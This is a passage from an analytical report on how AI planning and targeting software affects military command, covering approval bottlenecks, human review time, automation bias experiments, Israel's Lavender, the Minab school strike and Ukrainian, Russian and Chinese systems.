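Jensen and Strohmeyer's "networked" staff keeps the sections but gives each a small human team and its own agent. In the "relational" staff, agents take over the sections and form competing teams that each write a plan, and the commander picks one of the plans. In the "adaptive" staff, a small group of officers works with a planning agent, while other agents keep revising the plan as supplies, readiness and the enemy's movements change. Jensen and Strohmeyer tested each design against a Chinese blockade,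 a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a landing, and the adaptive staff scored highest.

Three language models, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, scored the designs. Experienced officers helped develop and criticise the designs in three workshops, but the scores show which description the models preferred, not how fast a real staff would work. The study received funding from the Pentagon's AI office, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies AI software to the armed forces. The study's main recommendation is to run several years of wargames between competing staff designs, which is sensible because the study cannot show which design is best.

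The Army War College has watched officers use Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame about the Pacific in which a team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play the team realised it would not work, yet one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost.

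In another exercise that month, officers drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the officers nor Donovan considered the possible effect on it until the instructor raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise does not support so broad a conclusion, since the officers missed Taiwan too and Donovan was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first game is more troubling because it concerns how people treat a plausible plan, and a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

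They advise officers to think about a problem before asking the software. This is probably wise, but it can use up most of the time the software saves. If a crew thinks for 15 minutes and the software then takes one, planning takes 16 minutes instead of 19.

### The approval bottleneck

Suppose a crew takes 19 minutes to plan and the commander takes 10 to approve, for a total of 29. If software cuts planning to one minute, the total falls to 11. Planning is 19 times as fast, but the whole process is only about 2.6 times as fast. Even if planning were instant, the commander would still take 10 minutes to approve.

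More options can make those ten minutes longer. Suppose the commander was comparing five options and spent two minutes on each.

| Who plans | Options | Planning | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Software | 5 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Software | 14 | 1 minute | 28 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Software | 30 | 1 minute | 60 minutes | 61 minutes |

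With 14 options the software saves no time, and with 30 the process takes more than twice as long as it did without software. At two minutes each, the 300 options per problem from DASH 2 would take ten hours.

Better options, by contrast, speed up approval. A commander who reviews plans one at a time and stops at the first viable one looks at about two on average when 48% are viable, and barely more than one when 97% are. Approval time would fall from about four minutes to two. A staff should therefore probably use the extra computing time to check and discard plans, and show the commander two or three that differ in important ways. Software that ranks the plans also determines which ones the commander never sees, so the staff needs to know what criteria it uses. If it favors faster strikes, a slower plan that puts fewer civilians at risk may never reach the commander.

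Faster planning can also create a queue of plans awaiting approval. A crew that needs 19 minutes for each plan sends the commander about three an hour, and a commander who takes ten minutes over each can approve six. If the crew starts sending 60 an hour, 54 are still waiting at the end of the first hour, and the last of them will wait another nine hours. The commander could hand some approvals to subordinates, approve whole classes of target at once or spend less time on each plan. Each of these changes who decides or how carefully, and the software was not supposed to change either. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) similarly argues that judgement becomes more important in strategy as analysis becomes plentiful.

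A commander can instead use the saved time to think. If the situation allows 29 minutes and planning takes one, the commander has 28 minutes to question the plan, call a subordinate or ask a lawyer. This is the best use of the software when the enemy is still hours away.

A mobile launcher that drives away within 10 minutes would still escape a process that takes 11. The commander would also have to approve the strike faster, so that the weapon could arrive before the launcher leaves.

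In an engagement that lasts seconds, there is almost no staff work for AI tools to speed up. A ship's crew facing a fast missile doesn't draft courses of action. Staff tools can help the ship only beforehand, when headquarters sets the limits within which it may fire automatically. If friendly bombers turn for home early, for example, a staff that can revise those limits in a minute is more likely to get them to the ship before the bombers arrive.

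## What a supervising human can do in the seconds available

In the last seconds of an engagement, when faster staff work no longer helps, armed forces usually have a person either approve each attack or watch the machine and stop it if something looks wrong. Whether that person catches a mistake or simply approves it depends on what they can see, how much time they have, and how far they trust the machine.

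### What a real check requires

A Patriot operator who sees only a missile icon has little basis for overruling the system's classification. To check it, the operator needs evidence beyond the icon, such as data from another radar, the object's height and speed, or a list of friendly aircraft due to return.

The operator also needs to know what the controls do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes how a Patriot battery came to shoot down the American F/A-18 in 2003. After the earlier loss of the British Tornado, the Army had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would need an extra human step. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system fired automatically. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

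Supervisors must also know where the software is weak. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use over Ukraine until its developers added Ukrainian images. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are too old to describe today's models, but they show why a supervisor should trust Maven's identifications much less when visibility is poor.

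Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval is a formality if the supervisor would have given it whether or not the target was correct, and a headquarters can measure this. If 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong and supervisors reject only 2% of all recommendations, they catch at most one mistake in five. A headquarters could get a better estimate by planting known mistakes in exercises and counting how many supervisors approve.

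### How long it takes to understand a scene

Some of the best evidence on how fast people can take over from a machine comes from research on self-driving cars. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. According to ARI's summary, people gained little useful awareness in less than about three seconds, improved up to about seven, and gained less from extra time after that. This pattern applies to their memory of where the cars were, while their judgements of speed kept improving up to 20 seconds.

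The viewers had nothing else to do and knew that questions were coming. They also didn't have to work out whether something that looked like a car was one, whereas a weapons supervisor has to decide what the object is and whether to overrule the machine. The captain of the USS Mason had 9 to 15 seconds to make that decision, with a practised crew that was already following events.

A captain who has just turned from other work may need about seven seconds to take in the scene and at least nine more to decide, or 16 in all. In the earlier example of a ship facing the faster missile, the crew had 15 seconds left to decide after allowing for the equipment's delay. This rough addition suggests that a captain who is already watching could decide in time, but one called to the screen at the last moment could not.

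### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A supervisor with enough time can still misuse the machine's advice. Automation bias leads people to accept bad advice without checking it adequately. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it came from an algorithm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the members of the public were all 25 or younger and had been to university. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, one at a time, and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers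 randomized whether the advice was right.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
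| Received correct advice and did not change their answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

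The finding on algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks because many of the supposed rejections may be people who had the right answer and kept it. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, there were about 1,580 rounds with advice. The count includes 1,592, so it can have excluded almost no rounds in which the person was already right and the AI agreed.

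The finding on automation bias is better supported. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, against the public's 52%, but the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. West Point's training may explain the gap, although the study cannot show that. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

Real supervisors may do worse than the cadets. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. An officer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has good reason to trust the next one, and so may not notice if it is wrong.

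### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza to list suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects and that the army knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

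Twenty seconds may be enough to check that a target is male. That check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man it had confused with a fighter. A supervisor can check every target and still miss the most common kind of error if the check doesn't test for it.

The Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said their rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. Both this account and the officers' could be true, since the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in practice.

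Kahn and colleagues think reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. The evidence on both sides comes largely from press interviews, so it does not settle how long a typical review took. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who set the confidence level mattered more than the officers who reviewed individual names. With a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people includes 3,700 who should not be on it.

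The deadline was also partly Israel's own choice. Reviewing the list at 20 seconds a person would take about 206 hours. Ten minutes a person would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly five working weeks for 30 officers. A target may move before a longer review ends, but an army drawing up a list of people usually has more control over its timetable than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

### The pace of strikes in Iran

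The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven on 28 February 2026, the first day of their war against Iran, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about one target every 86 seconds. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which is one every 3.3 minutes over 30 days, or about one every four minutes if the total took 38 days.

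These averages do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can review different targets at once. If each review took 30 minutes and a new target came up every 86 seconds, about 21 reviews would be in progress at any time. A large headquarters could manage that, and it could do much of the work before the war, since naval bases and radar stations don't move. At two hours per site, 50 analysts could review 1,000 sites in five working days.

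The averages also don't show that the reviews were careful. Suppose analysts had spent weeks on 900 of the first day's targets, and one officer had approved the other 100 in an hour. That officer would have had 36 seconds for each, but the average for the day would still be one target every 86 seconds. To find out what happened, an investigator would need records of how long people spent on each target and how many they rejected.

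Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets, but he gave no figure. He may be right about targets that staff found during the fighting, but this is less likely for fixed sites that had been in American files for years, including the site of the campaign's most notorious mistake.

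### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Other counts differ somewhat. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths.

Little doubt remains about who fired. The New York Times (2026) reported that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as attacks on the neighbouring naval base, and that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to the United States. The school was once part of that base, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016.

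Most accounts agree that the Americans relied on old intelligence but disagree about how much AI contributed. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. It reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

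In September, accounts of an unreleased Pentagon review gave AI a larger role in the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. The headline goes further than the reported findings, since AI is only one of the three causes.

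According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note that the site was a school. If so, the US already had the correct information, but it didn't reach the people who approved the strike. A person with a few seconds is unlikely to find such a note, but software could easily search for it.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about flaws in its target databases, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

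The Pentagon itself has published no findings. In March it opened a formal investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign. Lawmakers say the officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then withheld it, according to KEYT. In July they demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers would withhold the report until at least 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

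On the evidence so far, a few more seconds before the strike would not have saved the school. The wall had stood for about ten years, and someone could have corrected the record at any point in those years. Similar errors happened before modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States blamed on outdated maps and databases.

AI may still have made the mistake more likely. If software lets a smaller staff prepare many more strikes, fewer people look at each one, and an old error is more likely to go uncaught. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up these errors.

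### A minimum time to decide

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and the rule would exempt urgent defensive systems. ARI chose five seconds as the low end of the range in which human judgement is possible. It says operators also need training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation.

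The exemption is reasonable, because a five-second wait against the faster missile in the earlier example would cut the time left to notice a miss and fire again from about seven seconds to four.

But the exemption also excludes the cases in which seconds matter most. A Patriot battery defending itself would probably be exempt. Even if it were not, five seconds would probably not be enough for a person to assess and override a recommendation. ARI considers even ten seconds too short, and says the operator in the Tornado case had less than that.

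The rule would not have changed the reported Lavender reviews either, since they already lasted 20 seconds and people made the decisions. It probably would not have applied at Minab, where people approved a strike on a fixed site.

A human check could matter more for weapons that search for their own targets. When the drone boats in the earlier example mistook a ferry for a landing ship, their link was working but no rule required a person to look. An operator might have noticed the passenger windows after five seconds with the camera picture. Under such a rule, the boats would have needed a waiver to attack once the link failed, and a commander trying to hold the strait would have wanted one.

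A minimum delay also does not guarantee that anyone pays attention. If 60 drones arrive together and the system starts 60 five-second countdowns at once, a single operator has five seconds to review all of them. To be useful, the law would have to limit how many engagements one person may supervise at a time.

### Automation momentum

The system's default action when time runs out matters as much as how much time the supervisor has. If the system attacks unless someone objects, an unsure supervisor has to interrupt a process already under way. "Automation momentum" is a useful name for the pressure to let it continue. By the time a supervisor sees a target, the software may have matched it to an aircraft, chosen a weapon and scheduled the attack, so refusing means undoing this work while others wait.

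One way to reduce this pressure is to make the process stop by default and require a person to give a reason for restarting it. The Army tried something similar when it put the Patriot launchers on standby, but the order to get ready also caused a launch. Separate controls for "ready" and "fire" would probably have prevented that automatic launch, though an officer who believed the icon showed a real missile might still have pressed "fire".

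If Lavender's reviewers had been required to write down the evidence against each person, they could not easily have finished a review in 20 seconds. At Minab, the planning software could have held back any target that lacked a recent photograph and a signed comparison with an older one, which would have given someone a specific reason to look at the wall. In a busy headquarters, though, people may start pasting the same text into every form, so someone has to read a sample of the forms.

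An enemy could exploit the pause when a system stops by default, as with the jammed drone boats. Stopping by default therefore suits planned strikes best, because delaying a strike on a naval base by a day, for example, usually makes little difference.

### Moving the judgement earlier

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) accepts that people will have less influence at the moment of action as systems become more autonomous. It divides systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people evaluate each recommendation. In the middle, supervisors step in at fixed points and carry out mandatory reviews. At the highest, people exercise their judgement beforehand, by setting limits and testing the system. The paper also recommends human checkpoints wherever an operation might escalate, and logs that others can audit.

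Of the three remedies, this one would have had the best chance of preventing the strike on the school. If analysts had been required to review each target record once a year, they would have looked at the Minab site about ten times between 2016 and the war. Even if they had only a 30% chance of spotting the change each time, the chance of missing it all ten times would have been less than 3%. That chance would be higher if analysts tended to copy the previous year's entry, so a different person should do the review each time.

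Software could do some of this work. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks of military databases against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any discrepancies. These checks would give reviewers more evidence, and AI could run them on thousands of sites before a war begins. Lewis says armed forces don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

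Better identification equipment and training would probably have helped the Patriot crews more than extra seconds at the screen, and a clearer display may have helped the crew of the Vincennes more than extra time.

Lavender is a warning about this approach. Commanders using it apparently did exercise judgement early, by choosing how much error to accept, but a mistake made early can affect every target that follows. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. If commanders had regularly checked a sample of strikes against what they later learned about the people killed, they could have found out whether the error rate was really 10% and changed the threshold.

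Early judgements can also go out of date, as the record of the Minab site did, so the person at the end of the process is still needed. An officer with eight seconds to judge a missile icon cannot repeat the staff's analysis. The officer can still answer one narrow question, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on that path, if the staff has already put the answer on the screen.

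## Whether faster machines shift decisions to headquarters or to junior leaders

The officer who assesses a missile icon on a display may be aboard the ship or, if the links are good enough, at a headquarters hundreds of miles away. AI can shift the decision toward either one. Shared maps, live video and central software let senior commanders direct actions that once only a platoon leader could see. But when links are jammed or an engagement is very short, the decision falls to whoever is at the point of contact, or to a machine if nobody there can act in time.

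### The pull towards headquarters

Suppose an enemy truck stops in the open for ten minutes. If a report has to pass through four people who take three minutes each, the order to strike is ready after twelve minutes, which is too late, so headquarters has to let the unit at the front decide. If software cuts each step to one minute, the order is ready in four minutes, and headquarters can keep the decision. Faster staff work can therefore take authority away from junior leaders, who had it partly because headquarters was slow.

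A brigade commander watching drone video can now follow events that only a battalion, company or platoon commander could see in earlier wars, and can send instructions almost at once. Modern War Institute's *Drones have changed the battlefield they have not solved the command problem* warns that this can lead to micromanagement. It compares the temptation to micromanage with an episode from August 1915, when the Russian officer Alexander Svechin's regiment was fighting near Buividy. Boundaries between units were shifting and communications were failing, but higher headquarters still instructed him to stay forward and support the flank of another corps. Today's headquarters would see much more, but a drone camera that shows where soldiers are may not show that they are exhausted or nearly out of ammunition.

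The senior officer may still be right to intervene. Headquarters staff can see that three crews are chasing the same truck and send two of them elsewhere. They may know that a friendly patrol is behind the treeline, or that a ceasefire starts in an hour. When weapons are scarce, the drone that one company uses on a truck may be the one another company needs to stop an assault.

Commanders' limited attention restricts how far control can be centralized. A brigade commander who spends two minutes on each small fight can direct 30 of them in an hour and do nothing else. Software that monitored every fight and recommended actions would remove much of this limit, so central control becomes more practical as the software improves.

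### The pull towards the point of contact

A headquarters can direct a fight only while it can see what is happening. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukrainian units expect the enemy to contest the air and the radio spectrum throughout a fight. US Army units still tend to assume that higher headquarters will have prepared the battlefield before they move. A company trained on that assumption may wait for help and instructions that cannot reach it.

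Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, argue that surprise lasts only while a force keeps up a fast and unpredictable tempo, and that this tempo requires decentralised command. The two Finnish officers believe their country would not have survived the Winter War of 1939 if it had favoured static trenches over mobility and counterattacks. One war with many causes is weak evidence for a general rule, though their reasoning is consistent with the problem of orders arriving too late.

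Drones in a swarm can coordinate with each other without central control. Authority then moves past the lieutenant to the machine, so decentralisation can leave a junior leader with more to decide or with almost nothing. The lieutenant can choose the target if an engagement lasts five minutes, but if it lasts five seconds, he or she can only set limits before launch, and headquarters may already have written those.

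### Sending less information down

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) makes the most detailed case that AI can strengthen mission command. It argues that mission command depends on an uneven flow of information, in which plenty of detail moves up from the field and short guidance about the commander's intent moves down. Headquarters now collect so much data that staffs struggle to keep the guidance short.

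Matei and Reed would have software filter information for commanders in two steps. The first, "condensation", turns raw video and written reports into organised data. The second, "distillation", picks out what each commander needs, based on a few questions the commander has chosen in advance. Instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets one message that the main supply route is cut and another is available. A short message is also more likely than live video to get through a jammed network.

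Their clearest figure comes from a simulation by West Point engineering students, in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. That would be fast enough to catch the truck that stops for ten minutes. But the figure does not show who approved the shot. If a general did, the software saved time without giving the captain any more authority.

Matei and Reed acknowledge that greater visibility can tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. They want the software to offer junior leaders options instead of directives, and they want training and doctrine to protect their initiative.

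But their design may make this harder. Higher headquarters would see the whole battle in depth, while tactical teams would see only a selection. Mission command traditionally relied on the person on the spot knowing something the general did not. If headquarters knows more than a captain about the ravine in front of the company, the general has more reason to take over.

Whoever controls the selection can also influence the captain without giving an order. If the commander's questions are about enemy armour, the software might leave out a report of families sheltering in a barn, and the captain could then act without knowing they are there. Junior leaders would be better protected if they could open the original reports and change what the software sends them.

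### Losing the practice of command

Even if junior leaders keep their authority, they may become worse at using it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly grasp what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves. They argue that software that makes these judgements for officers deprives them of that practice.

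Without software that recommends decisions, an officer has to study the situation, commit to a view, act on it and face the consequences. When the software gives a recommendation first, the officer only has to decide whether anything is wrong with it, which is easier and exercises a different skill. As the officer's own judgement weakens, mistakes in the recommendations become harder to spot, so the officer is more tempted to accept what the software recommends.

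Suppose a captain faces 20 tactical decisions a week in training and accepts the software's answer to 14 of them without working out an answer first. Over 100 weeks, the captain practises 600 decisions instead of 2,000. Nobody knows whether 600 is enough. It may depend on whether the 600 include difficult decisions, and a captain who turns to the software whenever a problem is hard will practise mainly on easy ones.

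The evidence for this loss of skill is mostly indirect. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. That research measures how people respond to advice when they receive it, not how their abilities change over years. The West Point cadets described earlier were much less likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because they had to give their own answer before seeing it.

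The Patriot force before 2003 is a better example of military skill loss. Its officers had become worse at keeping track of aircraft because their training was narrow, not because they relied on AI, but the case shows that people can lose a skill they need while still training hard. A direct test would follow one group of officers who trained with AI recommendations and another who trained without them, then have both groups command an exercise with the software switched off.

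Software could also give officers more practice. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon 2025) calls for soldiers to play more tactical decision games and train constantly in simulated battles. A lieutenant who now leads a few large exercises a year could fight several simulated battles in an afternoon. This would help most if the lieutenant had to make a plan before seeing the software's.

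Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write down their reasoning for later review, that officers make a habit of challenging recommendations, and that headquarters stay able to work without the software. Each of these takes time, so a force that measures its staff only by how fast they produce orders will be tempted to drop them.

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, grew out of a problem with late information. In 2014 volunteers used reconnaissance drones to direct artillery in eastern Ukraine, but the target had often gone by the time the coordinates had passed through a chain of radio calls. The volunteers began work on a shared digital map, according to ZN.ua (2026). CSIS dates the map to 2016 and says Delta grew one application at a time as front-line units asked for new functions, such as live video and secure messaging.

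*Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes how Ukrainian units now share targets, based on what Andreasen observed while assigned to the US military's assistance group for Ukraine. An operator chooses about 30 live drone feeds in Vezha, Delta's video service. Image-recognition software called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in a feed from another unit. A person checks the picture, classifies the object and puts it on the shared map with its coordinates, the time and the name of the reporting user. Any unit with permission can see it, and one with a drone in range can attack without asking, because the local commander has already delegated the authority.

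People also pass targets between units. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* describes a case in which a duty officer entered a Russian soldier's coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed. The duty officer then sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. In September 2026 Ukraine introduced another tool, an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet, without using the radio (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*).

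In these accounts, software finds possible targets and spreads the information. People confirm the target and decide which crew gets it, and a commander decides whether to engage or has delegated that authority in advance. The authority had to move down because there were so many targets. In September 2024 Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. That rate is more than one a minute, day and night, too many for any single headquarters to examine properly.

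Delta has also given senior commanders more control. In early 2026 Ukraine added Mission Control to the system, in which crews record their drone, launch site, route and task. Commanders can see which crews, drones and tactics work best, according to *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said it would speed up decisions "without manual mode and intuition" (quoted by NextGen Defense).

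The records feed automatically into a system that awards drone units points for confirmed kills and gives the best units priority for new equipment. This lets the centre influence crews without ordering any particular strike. Suppose a truck is worth five points and a machine-gun position two. A crew that needs new drones may go after the truck even if the machine gun is holding up friendly infantry nearby. A ministry could redirect thousands of crews overnight by changing the values. That may be useful if destroying more Russian trucks would help the whole front, but the local commander may disagree with the priority.

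Ukraine's plans would strengthen headquarters further. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, wants one system to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Human commanders would still decide, but a brigade commander who rejects a recommendation that the general can also see may have to explain why, so accepting it is safer for the commander's career.

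Most of Ukraine's drones are still far from autonomous. Hunder reported in June 2026 that pilots flew most drones on both sides. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but these functions mostly assist a pilot. In July 2025 Auterion said it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits, according to a Reuters report cited in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026). Ukraine makes or buys more than five million drones a year, so those kits would equip fewer than one in 150. Other companies supply guidance systems too.

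Germany, whose army inherited mission command from Prussia, is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany will adapt the software for its own forces but will not get access to Ukraine's combat data. Germany's experience should help show how much of Delta's success comes from the software and how much from the habits of the people who built it.

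### Russia's equivalents

Russia first tried to build a command system from the top. Its Unified Tactical-Level Control System was meant to let a commander see every unit on a map and direct it with a click, as in a computer strategy game, according to the military commentator Alexei Leonkov in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (August 2026). The project cost hundreds of millions of roubles but never became a working tool for the infantry. Leonkov blames its complexity and the need to re-equip everything from armoured vehicles to radios.

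Russian drone units adopted Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that civilians developed to meet demand from the front. CSIS sees the same bottom-up pattern in Delta, so even an army with a centralised tradition can adopt tools from below when its own system has failed.

Russia's defence ministry is now introducing Svod, which combines satellite data, aerial photographs and reconnaissance reports and processes them with AI. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced tests in August 2025. In July 2026 Major General Konstantin Nechaev, commander of the "Centre" group of forces, told Belousov that Svod had made automated fire possible and that its users spoke only positively of it, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (July 2026). This is weak evidence, because Nechaev was praising a favoured project to the minister. "Automated" could also mean anything from passing coordinates to a gun crew to choosing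 which gun fires. By November Russia had tested Svod in all six of its groups of forces in Ukraine, according to RIA Novosti (2026), though testing does not show that most units use it daily.

Russia also monitors individual drone pilots. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes an effort begun in 2025 that links video, strike results and performance to each pilot's personal identifier. The military wants this data to train AI. Like Ukraine's points, the data also lets headquarters compare crews it has never met. CSIS adds that common technical standards have not removed the institutional obstacles to connecting the whole command system.

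Sources disagree about how autonomous Russian weapons are. CSIS calls the V2U drone fully autonomous and says Russia is fielding such systems, but the same study says nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's journal in early 2026, found no evidence that any country had used an AI weapon without a human in the loop. Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, says Russia uses drones and missiles that keep homing on a target after losing contact with the operator. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that some search for and choose their own targets.

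Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of drone autonomy as the same. If a pilot picks out a tank and the drone finishes the attack after jamming cuts the link, a person at the front has still chosen the target. The evidence for this kind of autonomy is strong. If a drone flies to an area and chooses a target there, the people who wrote its target list and drew its search area have made the decision, possibly from far behind the front. The evidence that Russia uses such weapons is credible but thinner, and it does not show how often Russia uses them.

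A weapon that works from a commander's target list might suit a centralised army well. A general who does not trust lieutenants to use their initiative can give the list to a machine instead. Although the weapon acts alone at the point of contact, the general has more control over the choice of target than with a human pilot.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers call war that relies heavily on AI "intelligentized" warfare. Jensen and Kwon link the idea to China's plans for joint operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, which involve more information than people can process unaided. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In theory, a force fighting this way could understand a battle and act in it faster than its opponent.

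The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party. Its commanders share authority with political commissars, and party committees make the most important decisions in larger units. A committee cannot meet during a ten-second engagement. If China wants to fight at machine speed, the party will have to approve the conditions for using force in advance, as the leaders of any other military would, and accept that some machines or junior officers will apply them to events the committee did not foresee.

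AI may still appeal to the party because it offers speed without requiring as much trust in junior officers. For about a decade, the Chinese military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software that recommends decisions could help such officers, but it could also give them less practice, so the same weaknesses would remain if the network failed.

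Much less is known about what China can do in practice. Ropelewski says that China's reported AI work ranges from strategic planning to tactical targeting, but that it has not used these systems in battle. China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its published theory is therefore good evidence of what its military wants, but not of whether a Chinese brigade would wait for orders or act without them once jamming began.

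### American doctrine and American systems

The United States has nearly the opposite problem. Under its doctrine, junior leaders should use their initiative, but it is buying systems that would let headquarters direct them closely. In the US Army's usual process, as Andreasen describes it, a sensor sends a report up, intelligence staff check the report, a headquarters sets its priority, another cell assigns a weapon, and the order travels back down. A vehicle can reach cover while the report is still moving. Delta avoids most of these steps by letting the unit with the weapon see the report directly.

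In an early live-fire exercise, the 4th Infantry Division ran its whole targeting process, from division headquarters to the guns, on the new Next Generation Command and Control software, according to Soldier Systems' *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2* (2025). That connection could shorten the chain by letting a battalion call for fire without asking the division, or by letting the division choose each target for the battalion's guns. The difference may be only a setting that specifies whose approval the software requires.

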